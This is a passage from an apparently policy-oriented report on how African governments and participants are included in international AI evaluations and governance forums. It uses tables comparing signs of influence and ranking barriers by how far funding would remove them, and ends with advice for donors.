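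| Sign of influence | Kenya in the agent tests | African governments at the Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| A say over the agenda | Added tasks on fraud, but led no part of the exercise | Co-chairs from Estonia and El Salvador chose the main topics |
| A drafting role | Kenyan staff are co-authors of the report | The co-chairs wrote the summary |
| A change in the result | The new tasks became part of the tests | The summary stressed capacity, but left out the fund |
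| A right to continue | No documented right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools | Governments can negotiate over wording in 2027 |

Payment for participants' time is a fifth sign, especially for people outside government. A company can pay an employee to spend a week on a consultation, while a community organiser in Kisumu may lose a week's income by taking part. If the hosts pay only for her flight, they will mostly hear from people whose employers can spare them.

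Drafters who leave a text unchanged may still have considered a proposal and had good reasons to reject it. If the UN or a summit host answered each formal comment, as ISO does, outsiders could judge whether its reasons were serious.

### How much money would fix

The table ranks the barriers by how much money alone would help remove them, from most to least.

| Barrier | What money would buy | What would remain |
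|---|---|---|
| Computing for tests of released models | GPU time, interface fees and human graders | Payment problems and the need to renew funding |
| Working languages | Translators and interpreters | Informal talks in English |
| Too few officials | Salaries and temporary posts | Years of training, and experts leaving for jobs abroad |
| Too few local data centres | Chips and buildings | Slow power connections and purchasing, and a shortage of operators |
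| Visas | Fares and application fees | Refusals |
| Late documents | Faster reading and advice | The organisers' timetable |
| Invitation without influence | Paid time for participants | Organisers who keep control of the agenda and the tests |

A donor with $100,000 would therefore do better to pay for repeated language tests than to contribute to a new data centre. It could also attach conditions to its funding to reduce the barriers at the bottom of the table. For example, it could sponsor a joint exercise or conference only if the organisers agree to circulate drafts a month ahead, choose a country that admits African participants easily, and let at least one African team run its own tests.
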